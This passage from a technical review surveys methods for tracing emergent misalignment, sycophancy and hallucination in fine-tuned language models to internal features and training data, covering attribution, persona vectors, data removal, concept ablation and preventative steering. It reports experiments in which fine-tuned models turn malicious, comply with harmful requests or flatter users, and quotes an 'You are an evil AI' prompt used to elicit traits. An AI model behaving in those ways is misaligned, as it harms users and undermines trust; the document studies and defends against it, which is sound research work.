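$$\Delta L \approx \delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

The same $g$ serves for all two million features, and each then needs only a few multiplications.

Take an activation of two numbers, $a$ = (5, 2), with an average of $\bar a$ = (1, 0) and a feature direction $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along $d$ is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, and the average reading is 0.6, so the feature is 4 above average. Suppose the gradient for a misaligned answer is $g$ = (−0.5, 0.25). Then $g \cdot d$ = −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and

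$$\delta = -(-0.1)\times 4 = 0.4$$

Setting the feature to its average would raise the log-loss by about 0.4, which multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compute $\delta$ for an acceptable answer to the same prompt. If its gradient is (0.05, 0.025), then $g \cdot d$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = −0.2, so the feature was making the acceptable answer less likely. The two $\delta$ values differ by 0.6, so returning the feature to average would cut the odds of the misaligned answer over the acceptable one to an estimated $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%, of what they were. Subtracting cancels effects that the two answers share, such as a feature that makes any English reply more likely. The researchers then average over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

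A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and the answer depends on it. It scores zero if it makes no difference to the answer, or if it is at its average level, even when adding more of it would steer the model strongly. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between $a$ and $a'$, for instance where the loss curve has flattened out.

The researchers tested this on two faults. The first was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, for which they collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. The second was a model's tendency to sometimes endorse a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, for which they collected 148 pairs. For each fault, they took the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, and steered with all of them. More of the features chosen by attribution than by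 activation difference could increase or reduce the fault, and their average effect was larger.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages activation difference. Six of Wang and colleagues' ten strongest features ranked below 100th, so a list of 100 features would have missed them. But a shorter list takes less work to test, and the researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow after broad training, when many features change for reasons unrelated to the fault.

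One feature ranked first by attribution for both faults and had the strongest steering effect on both. The researchers called it "provocative". It is most active on long, heated political writing, the output words near its direction include "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are probably percentage points, because the model steered toward misalignment had shown none beforehand, which would leave a relative increase undefined. The team's earlier paper also reported such effects in absolute terms.

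Attribution and steering together are stronger evidence than steering alone, because they suggest that the feature contributed to the answers the models gave without steering. The two faults could still have different causes in training, since the shared feature may intensify whatever a model is already inclined to do, turning agreement into flattery in one model and bad advice into malice in the other. Attribution also examines only one model, so it can't show what training changed. A feature with a high attribution score could have been just as active before the fine-tune. A feature suspected of being a product of training should therefore show both a change in activity and an effect on the answers.

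Both rankings also depend on the dictionary. An SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for something that only later training created, and Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tunes might require a dictionary learned from both models, such as a crosscoder. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tunes, explains that each feature has one direction for reconstructing the original model's activations and another for reconstructing the fine-tuned model's. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If one direction's length is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a crosscoder with an SAE trained directly on the fine-tuned activation minus the original one, which removes most of what the models share before the dictionary is learned.

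### Reading the raw difference

For narrow fine-tunes, the difference may be informative without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, they averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens:

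$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{j}(x_n)\big)$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th text, $N$ is 10,000 and $j$ is the position of the token. (This $\bar\delta_j$ is a vector, unrelated to the attribution score $\delta$.)

A method called Patchscope translates these vectors into words. The investigator gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in a simple pattern, replaces the activation at the last token with a multiple of the vector, and sees which words the model predicts next. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For one trained to favor cats using only lists of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

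The team also steered the fine-tuned models with the differences, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. Across the test models, steered answers resembled the training data in subject and format. The team left the cat-loving model out of this comparison because its training data contained only numbers.

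To check that they weren't reading meaning into the words after the fact, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent that had no information about the fine-tuning. The agent could also question both models, and a separate model graded its description of the training objective. The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including six with emergent misalignment and 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

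This recovers information about the training data, which the feature searches aren't designed to do directly, but the information is mostly about the data's subject. Words about stocks show that the data concerned investing, but they would presumably also appear after training on sound financial advice. They don't explain why the model became malicious on other subjects too. The difference is present on random web text, where the model isn't misbehaving, so its presence alone can't show that it produces the misbehaviour.

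The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset has the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by always favoring that subject. When the team removed the average difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models predicted their training data less well and unrelated text better, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

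Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for the broad training that released models go through. A method may succeed on them because of a signal that realistic training would not leave. The warning applies to much of the evidence on emergent misalignment, including the GPT-4o fine-tunes in which Wang and colleagues found their persona features, since each used data from a single field. Their steering results still stand, but the features may have been easy to find because the training was so narrow.

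### Comparing with a harmless fine-tune

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations whether or not it does harm. The secure-code control that Betley and colleagues used to compare behaviour can also help separate harmful changes inside the model from harmless ones, because a change that appears in both the insecure-code and secure-code models can't be specific to the insecurity.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used this control to test finetuned-minus-base vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests without the answers. They averaged the differences in activations, multiplied the average by three, and added it to four middle layers of the original model while it read a new prompt and generated the first three tokens of its reply. They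 did the same with secure code.

The test prompts were harmful requests from two benchmarks, 313 from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Training data | Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | Original model steered with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | StrongREJECT | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Insecure code | HEx-PHI | 28.67% | 35.33% |
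| Secure code | StrongREJECT | 9.90% | 0.00% |
| Secure code | HEx-PHI | 15.00% | 0.00% |

The original model gave no such answers on either benchmark, and only the insecure-code vector made it comply. The secure-code vector left nearly all of the model's answers coherent, so incoherent output doesn't explain its scores of zero. This supports the idea that the insecure-code vector carries something specific to the insecure data. The comparison is imperfect because Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length. If secure code moved the activations less, tripling its vector would still have given a weaker push.

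The secure-code model answered 10 to 15% of the harmful requests, about half as many as the insecure-code model, even though its fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful. Some of the loss of refusals therefore comes from fine-tuning on code in general, and the average difference does not reproduce that part. These benchmarks also measure willingness to obey harmful requests, and a model can be willing to do that without giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

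The strength of the steering also matters. In a separate series of experiments, Cao and colleagues steered the first 16 layers with the insecure-code vectors. At the vectors' measured size, only 1 of 313 answers was both harmful and coherent. At 2.5 times that size, 37.38% were, and at five times, none were, because almost no answers were coherent. In these layers, the average change from fine-tuning therefore reproduced the behaviour only when the team amplified it. The fine-tuned model may depend on changes that vary from token to token, which averaging removes.

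Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested similar vectors in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on insecure code. Syed measured how many answers to 115 prompts contained stray code, which is a side effect of the training data and not misalignment itself. The vectors passed the repair half of the induce-and-repair test. Subtracting each model's own vector at the last layer removed stray code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 answers. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length did far less in three of the models, and the result was borderline in Gemma. The vectors mostly failed the induce half, because adding them to the original models had almost no effect except in Qwen, where answers with stray code rose from 4 to 14.

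Syed ran the secure-code control in Qwen only. Along the insecure-code direction, a simple threshold distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy. For secure code, the accuracy was 50.0%, which is chance, and the effect size was zero. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data. An effect of exactly zero is odd, though, because training on 6,000 examples of any kind would normally shift the average activation at least slightly, and training on secure code clearly changed the behaviour of Cao and colleagues' larger Qwen model. The secure-code adapter may have learned very little, which would make it a weak control. Measuring how far each adapter moved the activations, and how well each learned its own task, would help to show whether this happened.

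## Can an internal direction be traced back to the training data?

Steering leaves a trained model's weights unchanged, so it can't show which data or reward led the model to use a direction. Many different training sets could have led it to use the same direction. For example, Wang and colleagues found raised toxic persona activity in models trained on bad answers from several unrelated fields.

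The model may also have learned the direction before the fault appeared. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports extracting directions for character traits at various points in pretraining and using them to steer the finished model. Even directions extracted early in pretraining could steer it. An investigator may therefore have to look for both the pretraining text from which the model learned the direction and the later data that made it more active.

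How a developer trains on the later data also matters, because the same data can apparently lead to different mediators. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Training a low-rank adapter made the model use a misaligned persona direction, but training all the weights on the same examples did not.

### Predicting a dataset's effect before training

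Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find a direction for a trait and use it to score training data. The investigator supplies only the trait's name and a description. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the research, Runjin Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 40 neutral questions and pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for answers that showed the trait and for answers that did not.

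The team concentrated on three traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which means making up facts. Steering along each vector produced the matching trait. They then fine-tuned the models on datasets designed to induce the traits, including one of wrong answers to maths problems. The further a fine-tune moved the activations along a persona vector, the more of that trait the model tended to show afterwards, and the correlation was strong. (The team also steered models during training to keep them from acquiring the traits.)

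Measuring that movement requires a finished fine-tune. To predict the effect beforehand, the team computed a projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write for a single example as

$$\Delta P = v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $y'$ is the answer the model gives before any fine-tuning. The vector $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer while the original model processes the prompt with a given answer. If $v$ has length one, $\Delta P$ is the reading of the training answer minus the reading of the model's own answer. The dataset's score is the average of $\Delta P$ over all examples.

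We can apply the direction from the earlier example, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), to a training set of three examples. In the first, the training answer has the activation (3, 2, 2) and the model's own answer has (1, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 1, 2), and its dot product with the direction is 4/3 + 1/3 + 4/3 = 3. The table gives the readings for all three examples.

| Training example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
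|---|---|---|---|
| A medical question with dangerous advice | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A coding question with a careless answer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A request for a villain's speech | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The dataset's score is 4/3. The villain's speech has the highest reading of the three training answers, but training on it should change little because the model would already have written something just as villainous. Subtracting the reading for the model's own answer distinguishes this example from the dangerous advice.

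The projection difference predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. But those datasets were built to induce the traits, so a careful reader might have predicted much of the result. A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team selected samples with high, low and random projection differences and trained a model on each group. The high group increased the trait more than the random group did, and the low group usually had the opposite effect. The pattern persisted after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the high-scoring samples were not obviously related to the trait. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

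Because the team trained on the selected samples, the evidence is experimental as well as correlational. It shows that data with a high projection difference can be enough to increase a trait. If a model trained on the whole collection developed the trait, though, those samples might not be the cause, since others might have produced it without them.

### What the projection difference leaves out

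Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference from an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L(z)$ the loss on training example $z$, and $a_{\text{test}}$ the activation on a test prompt. The estimated change in the test prompt's reading along $v$ is proportional to

$$-\,\nabla_\theta (v \cdot a_{\text{test}})^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

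The first factor describes how each weight affects the test reading, and the last describes how each weight affects the loss on the training example. $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

Three simplifications turn this into the projection difference. The first replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which drops the correction for curvature. The two remaining gradients each contain a matrix that links activations to weights, and the second simplification replaces the product of these matrices with the identity. This assumes that whatever the model learns on the training prompt carries over unchanged to the test prompt. This leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, the pull that training exerts on the activation along $v$. The third simplification approximates this pull by the difference between the activations of the training answer and the model's own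 answer.

The carry-over assumption should be least accurate when the training data look nothing like the test prompts, and the experiments fit this. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, then ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. The projection difference worked well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the questions used to measure evil. It was less reliable than influence functions on mistaken maths answers, but it was faster. It scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute $H^{-1}$.

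The effect of a dataset may come largely from a small part of it. Training on the whole insecure-code mixture gave an evil score near 1%, but training only on the most influential examples gave scores about ten times higher. Ranking examples by influence does not explain what makes them influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differed from model to model. Wrongness and assertiveness correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the retrained models less than selecting them by influence did.

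### Searching web text for the origin of a feature

These methods score fine-tuning data that the investigator already has. The pretraining text that might have formed a direction is far larger, and developers rarely publish it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for this text using SAE features from four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

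The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and a second copy, as a control, on good advice from the same field. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35.00%. The researchers then took the 200 features that differed most between the two copies in each field, chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steered the aligned models with each one. A fifth of these features caused misalignment.

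The strongest feature was one in Gemma 3 that is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it gave a misalignment rate of 62.08%, with 9.58% of answers incoherent. The best features in the other models gave rates of 16.25% to 35.00%. Features drawn at random from the same lists almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so the effect is not a general result of steering. But no fine-tune of Gemma 3 produced a rate above 35.00%, so the 62.08% shows what the feature can do under strong steering, not how much it contributed to the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

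The four models' training data are not public, so the team next substituted one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, divided equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had induced misalignment, they averaged the feature's activation over the tokens of each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages. These included fan-site descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and stories of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The documents for sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but no common subject.

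Vetter and colleagues then tested whether this text could produce the fault. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases. The training therefore affected the suspected mediator, but it did not produce the fault. For three features, the team turned suitable documents into conversations by having a model write a matching user request for each one and clean up the formatting. The highest misalignment rate after training on these conversations was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on the raw documents worked even less well, and the models often produced text resembling a web page instead of an answer.

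The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Trained on these examples, Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.42% with 9.58% incoherence. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% when trained on examples derived from Gemma 3's documents. Examples inspired by random documents gave 3.96% in Gemma 3, so the subject of the retrieved text contributed, but so did something about the question-and-answer format or the way language models write. The team could not separate the effects of format and writing style. Language models had also scored the retrieved documents for quality and misalignment before the final selection, so the team did not choose the text by feature activation alone.

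Even if the human-written documents had produced misalignment, that would not have shown that pretraining on similar text formed the feature. A feature for villains will be active on any villain's speech, including one written after the model was trained, so its activations can't be used to identify which text taught the model the concept. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without such documents and see whether the feature still forms, but the team didn't have the computing budget for this.

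### A diagnosis without internal probes

OpenAI traced one odd habit to a reward without examining any activations. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that something in the new model was the cause, but many things had changed at once.

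The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the company found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This is still a correlation. The prompt itself probably explains part of it, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask different questions.

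OpenAI then compared how each reward signal used in reinforcement learning had scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task without those words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Holding the task constant makes this better evidence than the usage figures. However, the responses with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Changing only the creature word in each response and scoring it again would have tested this.

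The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins also appeared without it. OpenAI measured these mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This shows that the model did not need the prompt to produce the habit, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused both increases, because another change during training could have done so. OpenAI suggests that the habit could spread when developers reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a suspicious number with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

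In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This removed a trigger but did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. That would have tested the training cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified that cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits several independent observations, but the company does not report the decisive experiment, a comparison between two otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward.

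The investigation succeeded without internal probes partly because the fault was a word that a program could count, and partly because OpenAI had the scored responses and their rewards. A persona vector is more useful for a trait such as sycophancy, which can't be detected by counting one word, but it still only helps find suspect data.

### Retraining without the suspected data

High similarity between a training example and a direction means the model represents the example much as it represents text with the trait. This is a good reason to suspect the example, but the model may have learned nothing from it, or may have learned the same thing from other examples. The natural test is to remove the suspected examples and retrain.

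In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an internal direction back to the training data for a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data, refused harmful requests but sometimes obeyed them if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The fault appeared after preference training on 378,341 pairs of responses, in which the model learned to favour the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one.

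The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction pointing from refusals to harmful answers, using activations from the model before preference training. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activation, taken from the same model, from the accepted one's. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. The top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests for which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference training.

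| Change to the training data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs prevented most of the fault, and the model's scores on maths and instruction-following stayed about the same. Two other random removals, of 3,000 and 12,000 pairs, gave harmful rates of 6.78% and 8.18%, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.86%. Swapping the responses reduced the fault further, but this is weaker evidence about the cause because it also adds new examples in favour of refusing. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking them by a language model's toxicity ratings worked better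 than ranking them by the direction, with harmful rates of 3.48% and 5.13% respectively.

For many behaviours, however, there may be no small set of training examples whose removal would prevent the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, activation differences, influence functions and a language model, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained language about feelings being valid, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such language less often.

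Poor ranking methods could have caused this failure, so the researchers also tested them on a fault with a known source. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave a misalignment rate of 18.72%. Removing a random half of the data lowered the rate to 13.94%. Removing the half ranked highest by a probe lowered it to 2.65%, and removing the half ranked highest by a language model lowered it to zero. The methods can therefore find the responsible data when that data forms a distinct group.

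Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours they studied already existed in the partly trained model as habits of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the fine-tuning data as a whole help cause the behaviours, but no particular tenth of the data is necessary, because the rest can bring out the same character. A behaviour that persists after some data are removed therefore doesn't show that those data played no part, just as a behaviour can survive the ablation of one of two components that can each produce it. Rosser and Lee used a small adapter and 1% of the usual fine-tuning data, so full-scale training may give different results.

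The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which fell when the researchers removed the top-ranked examples and did not increase when they trained the model only on coding problems. When they trained it on the coding problems plus the quarter of all training examples that ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse again.

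## What happens when the suspected feature is blocked during training?

An investigator can retrain the model on all the data, including the suspect data, with one internal feature blocked. This tests whether the model still learns the fault when it can't use the feature in the usual way, whereas steering a finished model tests whether its behaviour responds to the feature.

Blocking a feature during training can have a different effect from removing it afterwards. Nadaf prevented misalignment entirely by removing his persona directions throughout a harmful fine-tune. When he let the fine-tune finish and removed the same directions only as the model wrote its answers, he eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The directions therefore seem to matter more for learning misalignment than for expressing it. Nadaf could not tell whether the finished model had other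 ways to produce the behaviour or whether removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where several rules fit the training data equally well. The investigator chooses directions that represent an unwanted concept, projects them out of the activations during training, and then tests the model without the projection.

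For one direction $\hat v$, the later layers receive $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$. This also changes what training can teach the earlier layers. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $h$:

$$\nabla_h L = g - (g\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

This gradient has no component along $\hat v$, because changing the activity along $\hat v$ at that layer can't affect the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the earlier layers to increase or decrease that activity.

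Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, using SAE features as the directions. In the first, the training data contained a spurious correlation with gender, and ablation completely stopped the model from relying on it. In the second, called double multiple choice, the model had to learn to answer the intended question and ignore the other. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task according to one abstract of the paper, and in 12 of 16 according to the abstract on the conference website. These results show that blocking a concept can change which rule a model learns. In diagnosis, a fault that survives ablation may still depend on the concept, through directions that the investigator missed.

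The team later applied the method to emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. For the tenfold reduction, the team took the differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those differences varied most. The team therefore needed a finished misaligned model before it could prevent the misalignment. This is a drawback for prevention but not for diagnosis, where the faulty model already exists.

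A model can still represent a feature when its layers are prevented from learning to write it directly. Nadaf also projected his persona directions out of the weight gradients, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream could not learn to write along them. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. One possible reason is that the matrices learned to write other vectors, which later layers converted into activity along the persona directions, as happened with the rank-1 adapter that Soligo and colleagues studied. The comparison with his activation experiment is imperfect, because the gradient runs trained only two types of weight matrix and the activation runs trained seven.

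### Preventative steering

In *Persona vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the opposite intervention, adding the direction for the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, adds the vector at one layer for every token. The added vector already makes the model more likely to give the bad answers in the training data, so training puts less pressure on the weights to shift toward the trait.

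As a simplified example, suppose the training data are most probable when the later layers receive a reading of 4 along $\hat v$, the original model produces a reading of 1, and training can change only the reading the model produces. The last column gives the reading after the experimenter removes the intervention.

| Intervention during training | Reading the later layers receive at first | Model's own reading after training |
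|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Add 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | 7 |
| Project out | 0 | 1 |

Adding 3 during training supplies everything the training data require, so the model's own reading stays at 1. Projecting the direction out also leaves the reading at 1, because the later layers receive 0 whatever the weights are. Subtracting 3 makes the final model worse than training with no intervention, because training has to compensate for the subtraction.

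Drake and Eberstadt observed this last effect in a real model. When they steered away from a misalignment direction during a fine-tune on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. The result held in three training runs, and random directions of the same size did not raise the rate.

Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering suppressed bad traits when models were trained on datasets that normally induce them, and largely preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a follow-up, two members of the team tested whether a model could still learn new facts under preventative steering. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. Because new facts resemble made-up ones to the model, learning them could also make it more likely to make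 things up.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to its original level cut accuracy to 37% and lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering, applied during training, achieved the same reduction in hallucination with 79% accuracy and little effect on MMLU. The model could therefore learn most of the facts without a general increase in hallucination.

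The same follow-up also showed that preventative steering can lower a trait even when the training data don't induce it. The researchers applied it while training on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which induced the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination still fell from their low starting levels to about zero. In the simplified example, this is like adding 3 when the reading that fits the data is 1, so the model's own reading falls to −2. A lower trait score after preventative steering therefore doesn't by itself show that the data were teaching the trait. The investigator also needs to know that the same fine-tune raises the trait without steering.

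An independent test found weaker suppression. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to 89–100%. Preventative steering at the strongest setting left sycophancy at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%. They steered only one layer, while the follow-up on facts steered every layer, which may explain some of the difference.

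MMLU and coherence held up in these tests, but the hallucination vector also made harmful requests much less likely to succeed. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their success rate on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and the added vector counteracted this. Each setting had only one training run, but the HarmBench drop appeared in all three models. A vector named after one trait can thus change what the model learns about another, so experimenters can't tell from the name alone what they have blocked.

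### Why adding a direction and removing it can both work

Projecting out a vector sets the model's reading along it to zero, which may not be neutral. Chen and colleagues noticed that their original models had negative readings along the evil and sycophancy vectors, so projecting out either one pushes the model toward the trait. They suggested that concept ablation might therefore work as a form of preventative steering.

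The projection used in concept ablation has two separable effects. It changes the activations that later layers receive, and it removes the gradient along the direction. One variant keeps only the first effect by subtracting the projection but treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. Another keeps only the second by leaving the activations alone and removing the direction from the gradient. Both variants were tried on the Qwen and Mistral models from the concept ablation work on emergent misalignment.

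| Version | Activity along the direction | Gradient along the direction | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | Removed | Removed | Large reduction in both models |
| Activations only | Removed | Kept | Nearly as good in one model, no reduction in the other |
| Gradients only | Kept | Removed | Most of the full reduction, in the model where the activations-only version failed |

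In one model, then, concept ablation may well work the same way as preventative steering, while in the other it works mainly by withholding the training signal. The team did not know why the dominant effect differed between the two models.

The simplified example suggests one explanation. In the activations-only version, the later layers always receive 0, but the gradient still pulls the model's own reading toward 4. Because the experimenter cancels every increase, the pull never weakens, and the reading keeps growing until the projection is removed. If 0 were already close to the value that best fits the data, the gradient would pull only weakly and the method would work. An investigator could check this without training by projecting the direction out of the original model and seeing whether its answers become more misaligned.

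Preventing the fault by removing the gradient is stronger evidence about how the original fine-tune caused it than preventing it by preventative steering. If removing the gradient along a direction is enough by itself to prevent the fault, then ordinary training probably produced the fault by changing activity along that direction. Preventative steering could succeed with a vector that ordinary training would never have used, as long as the vector makes the same bad answers more probable. Its success does show that the model can fit the data without a lasting change in the trait.

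### Penalising features that can induce and repair the fault

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used the induce-and-repair test to choose which features to block. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, selected features at layer 20 much as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-4o, and kept the best 20.

They then restarted the fine-tune from the original model with an extra penalty in the loss:

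$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\, f_k - f_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\, f_k^{\text{base}} - f_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $f_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rose in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those that fell. If a feature in $K^+$ has a strength of 2 in the original, raising it to 5 adds a penalty of 9 before multiplication by $\lambda$, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing. Unlike projection, this penalty allows the features to stay as strong as they were in the original.

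Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no extra incoherence, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence near its original level.

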